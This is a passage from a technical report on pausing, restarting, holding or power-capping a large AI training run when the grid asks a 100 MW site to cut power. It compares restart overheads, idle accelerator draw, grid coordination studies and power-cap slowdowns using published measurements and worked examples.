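Automatic retries work well for temporary faults but are useless while the cause remains. Only about four of the 61 automatic retries reached training, or 7 percent, which is worse than the rate for manual starts. Lablup points out that chains succeed 2.7 times as often as manual starts, but that compares a chain, which contains six attempts on average, with a single manual session. The success rate per retry is low mainly because a few chains kept repeating an attempt that could not succeed. One failed 30 times in a row after its first session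 had trained for 25 hours.

The median interval between automatic attempts was 11 minutes, but this is a poor measure of how fast the cluster could restart, because operators had set a delay of about 10 minutes. People usually reacted faster, with a median of 2 minutes, but sometimes took up to seven hours. Median total downtime was 1.9 hours in the four episodes that automatic retries resolved and 3.3 hours in the 17 that people resolved. Four episodes are too few to tell whether automation caused the difference.

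Most failed chains had software or network faults that a restart could not fix. Others failed because too few machines were available. The job needed exactly 60 of the 63 machines, and operators often used the three spares to keep suspect machines out of training. After one hardware replacement, nobody had renewed the software licenses for the new accelerators, so the scheduler could not assemble 60 machines and retries failed for hours.

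### Systems that shorten a restart

Engineers have shortened restarts mainly by preparing software in advance, keeping machines and processes in place, and loading the saved state from memory instead of storage.

Li and colleagues take the first approach with a system that records which parts of a container image a job uses when it starts, and fetches those first the next time. It also stores the installed packages as a ready-made bundle and reads pieces of a checkpoint in parallel. In tests on up to 1,024 accelerators, the system halved the time from loading the image to the start of training.

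Wan and colleagues leave the containers running on the same machines and restart only the training processes. They timed five code updates, from the request until the job resumed. Stopping the whole job and requeuing it took 454 seconds on 2,048 accelerators and 768 seconds on 16,384. Restarting in place took 46 and 65 seconds, respectively. This is the largest direct comparison. The time for a full restart grew fairly slowly, by 70 percent for eight times as many accelerators.

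In *FFTrainer*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report an even larger improvement, from 994 seconds to 29. They ran their tests on 128 RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards and compared their system with Gemini, the research system that keeps copies of the state in other machines' memory.

| Stage | Gemini | *FFTrainer* |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the failure | 15 s | 6 s |
| Creating containers | 392 s | 7 s |
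| Installing packages | 421 s | 0 s |
| Restoring connections and training state | 166 s | 16 s |
| Total | 994 s | 29 s |

Containers and packages took up more than 80 percent of the slow restart. *FFTrainer* nearly eliminates both stages by placing complete images on the machines beforehand, which any operator could do without adopting the rest of the system. The baseline is slow by production standards, since ByteDance needs two to six minutes for the same work. Excluding those two stages, the restart time falls from 181 seconds to 22, about an eightfold improvement. Much of that comes from loading the model while the machines are still connecting. Ordinary software loads the model afterward, because it doesn't assign each process its part of the model until the connections exist.

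*PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to recover from a machine failure without restarting the healthy processes. They pause at the end of a step while a spare replaces the failed machine, and the software rebuilds the communication groups and copies the missing state from memory. Recovery took 17.1 seconds on 32 A100 accelerators and 29.8 seconds on 512, compared with an average of about 150 seconds for an ordinary restart from a checkpoint. Rebuilding the groups took most of the time and accounted for most of the increase between 32 and 512 accelerators. On 128 accelerators, recovery took about equally long for models from 0.6 to 50 billion parameters, even though larger models have more state.

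The two fastest systems were tested on a few hundred accelerators, a scale at which connecting them still takes little time. Both also rely on copies in memory, which a site loses when it switches off its machines. Prepared images on local disks would survive the shutdown.

### Failures as evidence for planned restarts

These measurements come from real or simulated failures, ordinary job starts, connection tests and code updates, not from runs that stopped to save power. They are still good evidence for planned restarts in one respect, because connecting the accelerators, loading the checkpoint and running the first step are the same work whatever stopped the run.

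A planned restart can skip detecting and locating a fault, and the operator can time the stop to come just after a save. Wan and colleagues recorded about 55,000 interruptions of training jobs over three months, of which 17 percent were deliberate stops to change code or data. ByteDance needed about one minute to notice an ordinary failure and 2 to 15 minutes to find the faulty machine. Some faults took much longer, including a silently miscalculating accelerator that took more than eight hours of testing to identify.

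A planned restart may be slower in other respects. A failure usually removes one or a few machines while the rest stay on, with their software installed and files still in memory. Lablup saw restarts reuse files that an earlier session had left in the cache. If a site has turned off every machine, all of them have to boot and pass their checks together, and none of the measurements above covers that case.

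Some parts may also break for reasons unrelated to the pause. At the interruption rate of Meta's 32,000-accelerator job, a run on 8,750 servers would be interrupted two or three times in three hours. Idle machines probably fail less often than busy ones, but an operator restarting thousands of them should still have spares ready.

### Restarting the 100 MW run

The accelerators in the 100 MW example account for 70 MW, or about 70,000 chips at about 1 kilowatt each. Suppose the operator stops the run for three hours and ends its processes.

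In the fast case, the machines and containers stay ready, the run saves a checkpoint just before stopping, and storage performs as it did in ByteDance's 11,520-accelerator job. In the slow case, the run stops without notice midway between two checkpoints 19 minutes apart, the operator has to find and prepare machines again, and loading takes as long as it did on Lablup's cluster. The time to connect the accelerators is interpolated between Meta's two measurements.

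| Stage | Fast restart | Slow restart |
|---|---|---|
| Finding machines | 0 min | 5 min |
| Containers, packages and checks | 0 min | 5.7 min |
| Starting processes and building the model | 0.9 min | 0.9 min |
| Connecting the accelerators | 2.3 min | 2.3 min |
| Loading the checkpoint and data | 3.5 min | 33 min |
| Extra time for the first step | 3 min | 3 min |
| Repeating lost work | 0 min | 9.5 min |
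| Restart overhead | about 10 min | about 59 min |

The fast restart takes about 11,000 accelerator-hours and the slow one about 69,000, compared with 210,000 for the three-hour pause itself. A failed attempt would add to either figure. With 50 such curtailments a year, restarts would total 8 hours in the fast case and about 50 in the slow one, or 0.1 and 0.6 percent of the year.

If the operator knows when the curtailment will end, it can do most of this work before then. Accelerators do little computing while software starts and checkpoints load, so the site should draw not much more than the 40 MW it uses when paused, well below the 75 MW it is allowed to use during the curtailment. The operator could begin the slow restart 47 minutes early and have the run ready for its first step when full power returns. Restarting early would leave about 12 minutes of overhead after the curtailment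 in the slow case and 3 minutes in the fast one.

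## Holding a paused run in memory or releasing its machines

An operator can avoid a restart by holding the run, which keeps the training processes, their connections and the state in accelerator memory in place. Training resumes with the next step, but nobody else can use the machines in the meantime. Releasing the machines frees them for other jobs or lets the operator switch them off, but resuming then requires the full restart, which takes roughly 10 to 50 minutes if the stop was planned.

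### The power a held accelerator draws

The data in an accelerator's memory has no measurable effect on its idle power. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, filled the memory of four types of accelerator in stages, and power changed by less than 1 W. Memory chips refresh all their cells constantly, whether or not the cells hold useful data. Idle power depends instead on whether a process has the accelerator open. If one does, NVIDIA's driver by default keeps the chip's clock at full speed so it can respond quickly.

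| Accelerator | Rated power | Idle, no process | Idle, process open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 300 W | 54 W | 80 W |
| L40S | 350 W | 36 W | 103 W |
| H100 | 700 W | 72 W | 122 W |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 182 W | 234 W |

Waiting longer does not bring a loaded accelerator's power down. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, left one inactive for 34 minutes, and its power was still elevated at the end. They also monitored 756 accelerators of six types for a month and found the same pattern in training jobs.

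A driver setting that NVIDIA introduced in late 2025 removes nearly all of the extra draw. Vadari's B200 idled at 182 W with the setting on, even with a process open. An H100 reached its lower idle power within four seconds of finishing its work, and its next task took only about 0.15 seconds longer than usual. The setting worked equally well on four linked H100s. These tests used inference software, but such a delay would barely affect a training run with 3-second steps.

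The 100 MW example assumes that accelerator power falls from 70 MW to 10 MW, or by 86 percent. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) uses the same ratio for H100s, from 700 W to about 100 W. This ratio slightly overstates the reduction for newer chips. At the B200's idle power, 70,000 accelerators would draw 16.4 MW in an ordinary hold and 12.7 MW with the driver setting, so the hold would cut power by 54 or 57 MW instead of 60 MW.

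### Racks, networks and cooling

There seems to be no published measurement of a GB200 rack at idle, but its draw can be estimated from the power budget in Ardestani and colleagues. That budget allots 56 kW to a rack with 36 accelerators, including 34.6 kW for the accelerators themselves. If each accelerator fell to the B200's idle draw of 234 W and nothing else changed, the rack would draw about 30 kW, or 47 percent less. The actual fall should be somewhat larger because the CPUs and fans would also use less power and conversion losses would shrink. Fans took 6 percent of server power on a cluster in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026), though Meta's budget for the fans inside its rack is below 1 percent.

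Network equipment keeps drawing nearly full power when idle. Röllin, Jacob and Vanbever (2025), in *It Is Time to Address Network Power Proportionality*, cite estimates that its power draw falls by only 5 to 20 percent, compared with about 85 percent for servers. They also note that ports operators turn off in software may still draw power. At Meta's site, the switches inside and between racks have a combined power budget of about 35 MW, so a 10 percent fall would save only 3.5 MW.

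When idle, ordinary servers for storage and data preparation reduce their power draw further, but not nearly as far as accelerators do. In *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing* (2026), an idle Intel server drew 54 percent of its maximum power and an idle AMD server drew 66 percent.

There seem to be no published measurements of how much cooling power falls during a training pause, but the saving should depend on the weather. Ardestani and colleagues found that cooling at Meta's site used the most power in summer, occasionally more than planned. Holding a paused run on a hot afternoon, when air conditioning also strains the grid, would therefore probably save more cooling power than holding it in winter.

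### Faults and other work during a pause

Until a held run writes a checkpoint, its latest state exists only in accelerator memory, where a fault can destroy part of it. If the operator saves a checkpoint at the start of the hold, when the accelerators are otherwise idle, a fault forces a restart but loses no completed training. Xie and colleagues' method of swapping in a spare machine while the healthy processes wait could avoid even the restart.

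Accelerator memory is fairly reliable. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which covers two and a half years of errors on the Delta supercomputer, reports that the memory went over 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the accelerator hardware. A more ordinary risk is that training software often kills a job whose processes have stopped communicating for several minutes, so an operator planning a three-hour hold has to extend that time limit.

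The main advantage of releasing the machines is that other jobs can use them. In the 100 MW example, the paused site draws 40 MW but is allowed to draw 75 MW. The remaining 35 MW is enough to run about 41,000 of the 70,000 accelerators on other work.

| | Hold | Release, machines on | Release, machines off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of 70,000 B200s | 16.4 MW, or 12.7 MW with the driver setting | 12.7 MW if idle | none |
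| Time to resume | one step | 10–50 min | 10–50 min plus booting |
| Effect of a machine fault | restart or repair, and loss of unsaved work | needs a spare machine | needs a spare machine |
| Other work on the machines | none | yes, within the power limit | none |

### The pause length at which a release wins

Vadari calculates when it saves energy to unload an idle inference model, by dividing the energy needed to reload it by the power saved in the meantime. The same approach works for a training run. Let *D* be the length of the pause and *R* the restart overhead. A hold uses energy *P*<sub>hold</sub>*D* without making progress. A release uses *P*<sub>release</sub>*D* during the pause and *P*<sub>restart</sub>*R* afterward. The two are equal when

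$$D_{\text{energy}} = \frac{P_{\text{restart}}\,R}{P_{\text{hold}} - P_{\text{release}}}$$

The power figures cover the whole site because all of it waits during a restart. If the site draws 40 MW while restarting, a 10-minute restart uses 6.7 megawatt-hours (MWh). If the machines stay on, ending the processes saves 52 W per B200, or 3.6 MW in all, so it saves energy overall only if the pause lasts longer than 1.8 hours. With the driver setting, holding the run in memory draws no more power than idle machines do, so ending the processes never saves energy.

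Energy is a small part of the cost, however. Ardestani and colleagues point out that spending on data centers and accelerators far exceeds the electricity bill, so lost machine time is usually the better measure. A hold wastes the whole pause. A release also adds the restart, but other jobs can use a share *u* of the cluster's capacity during the pause. It therefore wins when *uD* is greater than *R*, or

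$$D_{\text{machine}} = \frac{R}{u}$$

| Basis of comparison | Break-even, 10-min restart | Break-even, 50-min restart |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, machines left on | 1.8 hours | 9.2 hours |
| Energy, accelerators' 10 MW idle draw switched off | 40 min | 3.3 hours |
| Machine time, other jobs use 58% of capacity | 17 min | 1.4 hours |
| Machine time, other jobs use 10% | 1.7 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Machine time, no other jobs | never | never |

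The 58 percent is the most that the example's 75 MW limit allows. At that level, the site gets 122,500 accelerator-hours of other work over three hours, while the restart uses between 12,000 and 58,000. Releasing the machines is clearly better in this case, even if starting and stopping the other jobs reduces the gain. If the site exists to train one model and has no other jobs waiting, the operator should hold the paused run in memory.

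Holding the run in the example cuts power by 60 MW and loses three hours of training, although the grid operator asked for a cut of only 25 MW. Holding it for 25 minutes in every hour would cut average power by 25 MW and lose an hour and a quarter of training. But the site would draw 100 MW for the rest of each hour, which would exceed its 75 MW limit.

### Coordinating pauses with the grid

Cheng and Nguyen simulate pauses across many training jobs together with the power network that supplies them. Their model distinguishes executed progress, all the training a job has completed, from saved progress, the part covered by its last finished checkpoint. A hold leaves both unchanged. A graceful stop requires the two to be equal, so the job must save first. An abrupt stop discards any unsaved progress, which the job must repeat later.

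The tests covered 40 cases on four types of day, using a standard simulated network with 73 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. Three campuses with peaks of 150, 300 and 500 MW ran 75 jobs. A planner chose when each job would train, save, hold, release and restart, and set the output of the power stations.

Pausing jobs helps only if the grid can supply them when they resume. In only one of the 40 cases, a plan that ignored transmission limits needed one line to carry 6.42 MW more than its rating. The full planner scheduled the same jobs within the original limits. Two simpler planners failed in eight cases each. One moved work toward low prices, and the other treated each campus as a pool of energy that it could shift freely.

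Holds alone achieved a median of 74 percent of the full planner's savings on the sunny day and 23 percent on the day of peak demand. When jobs could also release their accelerators, with a checkpoint after every two hours of training, these shares rose to 94 and 79 percent. Much of this gain depends on other jobs using the freed accelerators, so it is weak evidence of what a site with a single run would save.

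The exact timing of checkpoints mattered less. Choosing only the time of each job's first save, then saving at fixed two-hour intervals, kept at least 90.37 percent of the available savings in every case. The model assumes that training stops during a save. In two cases where Cheng and Nguyen shortened that stall to 0.59 seconds, choosing the time of every save individually was worth at most $11 a day.

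Jobs that save or restore at the same time compete for storage. From measured save and restore times, Cheng and Nguyen calculated that requests in one case would peak at 811 GB/s without coordination and 344 GB/s with it. Each campus had 200 GB/s. Spreading the requests out would take about three and a half minutes without coordination and one and a half minutes with it, both within the time reserved. They also ran a small real test with two jobs sharing storage. Each job took longer to restore when both started at once, but the pair finished sooner than when one started after the other.

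The simulated savings came to only $1.55 million over a full year, or 0.27 percent of the cost of running the power stations. Restarts took a fixed 15 minutes, or 30 for the largest jobs. When Cheng and Nguyen added 15 minutes to each of 25 restarts without changing the plan, 20 jobs missed their deadlines. The main tests also excluded the cost of idle accelerators, and a charge of $0.25 per accelerator-hour roughly halved the savings.

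In most of the tests, the planner used perfect forecasts of demand and renewable output. With day-ahead forecasts, coordination raised costs by about $16,600 on the peak day, when even perfect forecasts would have saved only $700. On the sunny day, coordination with day-ahead forecasts still saved about $10,000, compared with $55,000 with perfect forecasts.

### When the load returns

When a curtailment delays work, it usually causes extra demand later, which grid engineers call rebound. *Job-Level Workload Allocation for Data Centers Under Flexible Interconnections* (2026) simulates a 100 MW site that slows its jobs during three grid events in one day. The jobs used 26.0 MWh less than scheduled during the events and 28.7 MWh more afterward. An on-site generator and a battery reduced the rebound to 5.2 MWh because the jobs had less work to catch up on.

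A synchronized run that already uses the whole site at full speed cannot catch up this way. It returns to 100 MW and finishes three hours late. Those extra three hours use 300 MWh, while the pause saved 180 MWh. The difference of 120 MWh is the energy the site used by drawing 40 MW for three hours while the run made no progress.

The immediate problem when a run resumes is how fast demand rises. After a hold, demand jumps by 60 MW because all the accelerators start the next step together. The jump after a release is about the same size, for the same reason. The operator can make the rise more gradual by resuming under a low power cap and raising the cap in stages. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) reports that the Phoenix trial required power to rise over 15 minutes and stay below the earlier baseline, so that demand would not "snap back." *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*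 (2026) argues that contracts should specify recovery as well as the size of the cut.

Resuming a paused run quickly can occasionally be useful. After a fault on a transmission line, a nearby generator may speed up dangerously because it cannot send out all its power. *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support* proposes resuming paused jobs close to the generator to absorb some of that power. The jobs would have to be ready to start at once, because a full restart takes far too long.

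### Wear from repeated stops

Chips and their connections expand as they warm and contract as they cool, so repeated pauses could in principle wear them out. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes how sudden changes in current concentrate heat in connectors and solder joints while a training run is active, but no published study seems to measure whether repeatedly pausing accelerators for hours makes them fail more often. Evidence is also missing on whether accelerators last longer when they run cooler. *Sustainable Supercomputing for AI* (2024) found that power caps lowered their temperature but left that question open.

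Large runs already stop so often that a few more pauses with the machines left on would probably add little wear. For a run that fails every three hours, fifty pauses a year would raise the number of stops by less than 2 percent, although equipment cools more during a three-hour pause than during a ten-minute restart. Most failures leave nearly all of the cluster powered, so fifty complete shutdowns a year would be a new kind of stress for most of the machines. Without failure data, an operator has some reason to leave them on.

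## Capping accelerator power instead of stopping

A power cap keeps a run going at a lower speed, so the operator doesn't need to checkpoint or restart it. A cap can also match the requested power reduction. In the 100 MW example, it can cut exactly 25 MW, whereas a pause cuts 60 MW. Several field trials of curtailment have used caps. The slowdown depends on the depth of the cut, the kind of model and how hard the accelerators were working beforehand.

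### How a cap slows a chip

The operator sets the cap in watts. A controller on the chip compares it with the power the chip is drawing and lowers the clock of the arithmetic units until the draw is below the cap. A chip's power is roughly

$$P = P_0 + kV^2 f$$

where *f* is the clock frequency, *V* the voltage, *k* a constant that depends on the work, and *P*<sub>0</sub> the power that does not depend on the clock. A slower clock also works with a lower voltage, so near full power a small loss of speed saves a good deal of power. As the cap tightens, the voltage approaches its minimum and *P*<sub>0</sub> takes up more of what is left, so each further watt costs more speed.

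Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) tested H100 and H200 accelerators at power caps from 200 to 700 W in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, and the memory clock stayed the same at every setting. Work that mostly waits for data from memory therefore loses little speed. In a test of pure memory traffic, the H100 kept its full bandwidth even at 200 W. Dense matrix arithmetic was far more sensitive to the cap. Raising the cap from 500 to 600 W and again to 700 W made it about 10 percent faster each time, and the steps below 400 W had a much larger effect on speed.

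Ardestani and colleagues at Meta found a similar divide on the GB200, where matrix multiplications with fewer than about 1,500 operations per byte of data hardly slowed when the power limit fell.

Power caps also barely slow communication. In the 3-second step that Chaudhary and colleagues use, the accelerators spend 0.56 seconds at the barrier where they exchange gradients. If a cap cut the speed of the work in the other 2.44 seconds by a quarter, the step would take 3.81 seconds, and the run would lose 21 percent of its speed instead of 25. But the cap would not reduce power during the exchange, when the accelerators already draw less.

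Power caps take effect quickly. *GridPilot* (Constantinescu and Atienza, 2026) reports a test in which 90 simulated grid signals were sent to a machine with three V100s, which are older NVIDIA accelerators. Power reached its new level in a median of about 97 milliseconds and a maximum of 101. A large site would need longer because the signal has to reach thousands of machines, but 15 minutes' notice is more than enough.

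The operator can also use the 15-minute notice to control the ramp rate, which is hard to do with a pause. A 25 MW cut across 70,000 accelerators requires a reduction of 357 W per accelerator. Lowering every cap by 10 W every 25 seconds would spread the cut over the 15 minutes in steps of 0.7 MW.

### What a cap cannot remove

A cap saves no power when the accelerator already draws less than the cap allows. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that during inference, an accelerator rated at 700 W drew between 150 and 215 W while generating text under every cap from 280 to 700 W, and its speed varied by less than 2 percent. Pretraining keeps chips much busier, but a site that calculates its promised power cut from the caps instead of the measured draw may still deliver less than it promised.

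A chip may exceed a very low power cap because some of its power draw cannot be reduced while it works. The H200's memory alone draws up to 220 W. When Ujeniya and colleagues capped an H200 at 200 W during pure memory traffic, it still drew about 250 W, even with its arithmetic units at their minimum clock speed of 345 MHz (the maximum is 1,980 MHz). According to NVIDIA's *Managing Power Capping*, the B200 accepts caps from 200 to 1,000 W. But the B200 that Vadari measured drew 234 W while idle with a process open, so a cap near 200 W would leave almost no power for arithmetic. In *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), AMD's MI300X, rated at 750 W, did not reliably stay within caps below 400 W.

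Performance also becomes erratic at low caps. Ujeniya and colleagues saw large variations in efficiency at 300 W and below. Chips of the same model also differ. The memory in one H200 consistently used about 10 percent more power than in the others, which leaves less for arithmetic under the same cap. These differences average out across unrelated jobs, but in a synchronized run every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so tests on one or a few chips probably understate how much a low cap slows training.

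Capping accelerator power only weakly reduces the power used by the rest of the site. Switches and storage draw nearly as much as before, and cooling power falls by a smaller percentage than computing power because pumps and fans have minimum speeds. Constantinescu and Atienza estimate that a controller that doesn't account for cooling can miss the promised cut by 4 to 7 percentage points at the site's meter.

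### The power flexibility index

Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, propose a single number for how well a training job tolerates caps, the power flexibility index (PFI). They run the job without a cap and measure its accelerator power *P*<sub>max</sub> and speed *T*<sub>max</sub>. They then measure *P<sub>i</sub>* and *T<sub>i</sub>* at each of *n* caps and average the ratio of the two percentage losses:

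$$\text{PFI} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1 - P_i/P_{\max}}{1 - T_i/T_{\max}}$$

At a PFI of 1, speed falls in proportion to power. At a PFI of 2, cutting power by 30 percent reduces speed by 15 percent.

All five authors work for Emerald AI, which sells power-control software and would profit if training proves flexible. Their study covers 131 runs of about 30 minutes each on 8, 16 or 32 H200s, with power caps from 200 to 700 W. The runs make up 25 jobs, each with a fixed model, task and configuration.

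Some of the models are dense and use all their parameters for every piece of text. Others are mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only a few of their parts, called experts. One of these, gpt-oss-20b, has 21 billion parameters but uses about 3.6 billion at a time. The tasks were pretraining, the long first phase of training, and fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a little more training.

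| Type of job | Jobs | Range of PFI | Median PFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, both tasks | 14 | 1.10–1.52 | 1.27 |
| Mixture-of-experts pretraining | 7 | 1.24–1.57 | 1.43 |
| Mixture-of-experts fine-tuning | 4 | 1.79–2.67 | 2.10 |

This order probably arises because the mixture-of-experts jobs used memory more heavily, and a cap doesn't change the memory clock. With so few jobs, only the difference between dense training and mixture-of-experts fine-tuning is statistically clear. The high figure for fine-tuning is of little use to operators of very large runs, which are nearly always pretraining. Colangelo and colleagues also compared H100s with H200s on six jobs, three from these 25 and three others, and found a median difference in PFI of 3.5 percent.

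A job's PFI doesn't show how much the slowdown changes with the depth of the power cut. *AI Application Benchmarking* provides an independent example, reporting how fast H200s trained Llama 3 8B, a small dense model, under each cap. The last column divides the percentage cut in the cap by the percentage loss of speed.

| Cap | Tokens per second per accelerator | Cut in cap | Speed lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
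| 700 W | 34,107 | – | – | – |
| 600 W | 31,587 | 14% | 7% | 1.93 |
| 500 W | 28,339 | 29% | 17% | 1.69 |
| 400 W | 22,286 | 43% | 35% | 1.24 |
| 300 W | 14,245 | 57% | 58% | 0.98 |
| 200 W | 8,915 | 71% | 74% | 0.97 |

The average ratio is 1.36, well within the range Colangelo and colleagues found for dense jobs, although it uses power caps rather than measured power. Lowering the cap by the first 100 W reduces speed by only about half as much as a proportional loss would. At 300 W and below, the percentage loss in speed is at least as large as the percentage loss in power.

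The result also depends on which caps are averaged. When Colangelo and colleagues left out the 300 and 400 W caps for their 8-accelerator jobs, PFI rose by a median of 11 percent. Their larger jobs skipped those two caps, which affects comparisons between job sizes. On the same four power settings, pretraining the dense model Qwen3-32B had a PFI of 1.42 or 1.67 on 8 accelerators, 1.47 on 16, and between 1.23 and 1.30 on 32. Other settings also varied between these jobs, so the differences can't be attributed to scale alone, but they give no reason to expect that a run on tens of thousands of accelerators would be more flexible than the medians.

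PFI is also limited because it covers only the accelerators' power. In the 100 MW example, cutting accelerator power by 36 percent cuts the site's power by 25 percent. At a PFI of 1.27, this reduces training speed by 28 percent, so the ratio of power reduction to speed reduction is only 0.89 for the whole site.

Colangelo and colleagues designed PFI mainly for deciding how to share a power reduction among many jobs, a choice that doesn't arise at a site with a single synchronized run. They simulated a 30 percent reduction across 100 jobs and took more power from those with a high predicted PFI. This closed 63 percent of the speed gap between an equal split and a perfect one.

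### Meta's permanent power limit

Operators also use caps permanently, to fit more accelerators into a fixed power supply. Meta planned its 150 MW cluster of 83,000 GB200s this way. Each chip can draw up to 1,200 W, but the site can hold more of them if each draws less. Let *f*(*p*) be the speed of one accelerator at a limit of *p* watts, and let *h* be the power of the switches, storage and other equipment that it needs. A supply of *B* watts then supports *B*/(*p* + *h*) accelerators, whose combined speed is

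$$T(p) = \frac{B\,f(p)}{p + h}$$

Ardestani and colleagues simulated pretraining at several power limits before they had the hardware. They projected that lowering the limit from 1,200 W to 1,000 W would slow each accelerator by 5 percent, and lowering it to 900 W would slow each by 12 percent. But with the additional accelerators, the whole cluster would be 9 percent faster at 1,000 W and 6 percent faster at 900 W. They chose 960 W, which Meta later raised to 1,020 W.

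These projections look much better than the PFI medians. A 17 percent cut in power for 5 percent of the speed is a ratio of 3.3, and 25 percent for 12 percent is a ratio of 2.1. One reason is that both cuts stay within the top quarter of the chip's power range, where saving power slows the chip less, while PFI also averages in caps as low as 200 W. With the same two cuts, the H200s training Llama 3 8B would have lost about 9 and 14.5 percent of their speed, by interpolation. At 900 W, the narrower range of caps therefore accounts for most of the difference.

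The chip and the workload probably explain some of the remaining difference. The GB200's memory bandwidth stays constant down to 1,000 W but is 15 percent lower at 800 W. Meta was also considering mixture-of-experts models on a very large cluster, and such runs spend more of their time on memory and communication than a small dense model does. Meta's figures are also simulated, while the others are measured.

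A cluster that already runs at its best limit has little cheap flexibility left. *T*(*p*) is highest where its derivative is zero, which gives

$$\frac{f'(p)}{f(p)} = \frac{1}{p + h}$$

The left side is the share of its speed that an accelerator loses for each watt removed. The right side is the share of total power that this watt represents. At the best limit the two are equal, so the first 1 percent cut in site power reduces speed by 1 percent, and each further cut of the same size slows training more. Meta's increase from 960 to 1,020 W roughly fits this. It added about 5 MW, or 3.3 percent of the site's 150 MW, and made training 2 to 3 percent faster.

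A deep power cut slows chips much more if they already run below full power. Cutting an H200's power by 36 percent, from 700 to 450 W, slows it by about 26 percent in the Llama 3 8B test. If the operator already runs the chips at 500 W to save power, the same percentage cut takes them to 321 W and slows them by about 44 percent.

NVIDIA's own tests also suggest that newer chips have less room to save power without losing much performance. In *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles*, Narayanaswamy, Patel and colleagues (2025) lowered only the B200's clock until the data center's power fell by 5 percent, and performance fell by 10 percent. They attribute this to the chip already running at an efficient point and the rest of the system drawing as much power as before.

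NVIDIA also supplies ready-made power profiles, which adjust the memory, the links between chips and other settings along with the clock. For training, these saved the same 5 percent of power while reducing performance by only 1 percent. An operator could switch them on when the grid is short of power, but a site with a limited power supply has good reason to use them all the time. It then cannot offer the same saving again during a curtailment.

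### Why a run needs an even cut

Meta's rule of spreading a cut evenly over a job follows from the fact that the slowest accelerator sets the pace. Suppose the operator wants to take *P* watts from *N* identical accelerators. An even cut takes *P*/*N* from each. Cutting only *Q* of them takes *P*/*Q* from each, which is more, and the whole job slows to their speed. More generally, if accelerator *i* receives *p<sub>i</sub>* watts, the speed of a job limited by its computing is

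$$T = \min_i f(p_i) \;\leq\; f\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)$$

because more power never makes an accelerator slower, and the smallest *p<sub>i</sub>* cannot exceed the average. An equal share for every accelerator reaches the upper limit.

In the 100 MW example, an even cut of 25 MW leaves each accelerator with 64 percent of its power. Taking the 25 MW from only half of them would leave that half with 29 percent. In the Llama 3 8B test, an H200 lost about 26 percent of its speed at 64 percent of its rated power and 74 percent of its speed at 29 percent. The uncapped half would also draw less power because it would spend most of its time waiting for the capped half, so the operator could relax the cap somewhat and still save 25 MW. But much of the saving would then come from accelerators sitting idle instead of working more slowly.

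Accelerators differ, so equal power does not give them exactly equal speed. Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025), in *Lit Silicon*, studied machines with eight MI300X accelerators training small language models. The hotter chips ran more slowly and held back the cooler ones. Moving some power from the fast chips to the slow ones made training 3 percent faster at the same total power. Lowering the caps on only the fast chips instead saved 4 percent of the power with almost no loss of speed.

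A 4 percent saving on the example's 70 MW of accelerators would be 2.8 MW. The best settings changed slowly, and Kurzynski and colleagues tuned them only twice in three months. They tested individual machines, so the saving across a large cluster is uncertain. This is another saving that an operator could take permanently.

### Meta's Dimmer controller

Meta's system for changing power caps during operation is called Dimmer. Meta built it to protect the site's electrical equipment, not to respond to grid requests. The site's 60 main switchboards carry uneven loads, with about 160 kW to spare on average but less than 50 kW on 13 percent of them. Because Dimmer can lower the caps when a switchboard nears its limit, Meta can run the accelerators closer to that limit the rest of the time. Ardestani and colleagues report a gain of about 2 percent in the cluster's throughput.

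Dimmer repeats the following steps for each switchboard or smaller power panel:

1. It records the power draw every second and averages the readings over seven seconds, so that brief spikes do not trigger it.
2. When the average approaches 97 percent of the equipment's limit, it calculates how much power to reclaim.
3. It lowers the caps on the lowest-priority jobs first, treating all machines in a priority group alike. If that is not enough, it moves on to the next group.
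4. It restores the normal caps when a timer runs out.

Seven seconds is short enough to be safe because circuit breakers tolerate brief overloads. A main switchboard can carry 20 percent more than its rated power for about 45 seconds before its breaker trips. Power readings usually arrive within about a second, with rare delays of up to 4.5 seconds, and the machines apply new caps in less than a second. If a machine stops receiving the controller's regular signal, it returns to a cap that is safe for the whole site.

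Dimmer gives large jobs the highest priority to avoid creating stragglers. A panel supplies only a handful of racks, but capping them could slow a job that spans the entire site. Capping small jobs on the same panel instead slows much less work.

To test the controller, the Meta team lowered one panel's power limit by 22 percent and started a one-minute burst of high-priority work on some of its machines. Dimmer lowered the power caps on accelerators in lower-priority jobs to the minimum, and the average draw of the machines running those jobs fell by about 7 percent. The caps stayed at the minimum for six minutes after the burst, then returned to 1,020 W.

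The test is good evidence that the control loop works, but the cut was much smaller and shorter than the one in the 100 MW example. A grid request is easier to meet in one respect. It applies to the whole site, so the operator can lower every cap in the run together and avoid creating stragglers. Caps do not remove the power swings within each training step, which Meta handles with separate software.

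### The 100 MW run under a cap

A 25 MW cut reduces the accelerators' power from 70 to 45 MW, or by 36 percent. At the median PFI for dense jobs, this costs 36/1.27, or about 28 percent of the run's speed. Over three hours, the run falls 51 minutes behind. Other measurements give somewhat different results:

| Basis | Speed lost | Training lost over three hours |
|---|---|---|
| PFI of 1.27, dense jobs | 28% | 51 min |
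| PFI of 1.43, mixture-of-experts pretraining | 25% | 45 min |
| Llama 3 8B on H200s, starting from 700 W | 26% | 46 min |
| The same, starting from 500 W | 44% | 79 min |
| Holding the run in memory | 100% | 180 min |

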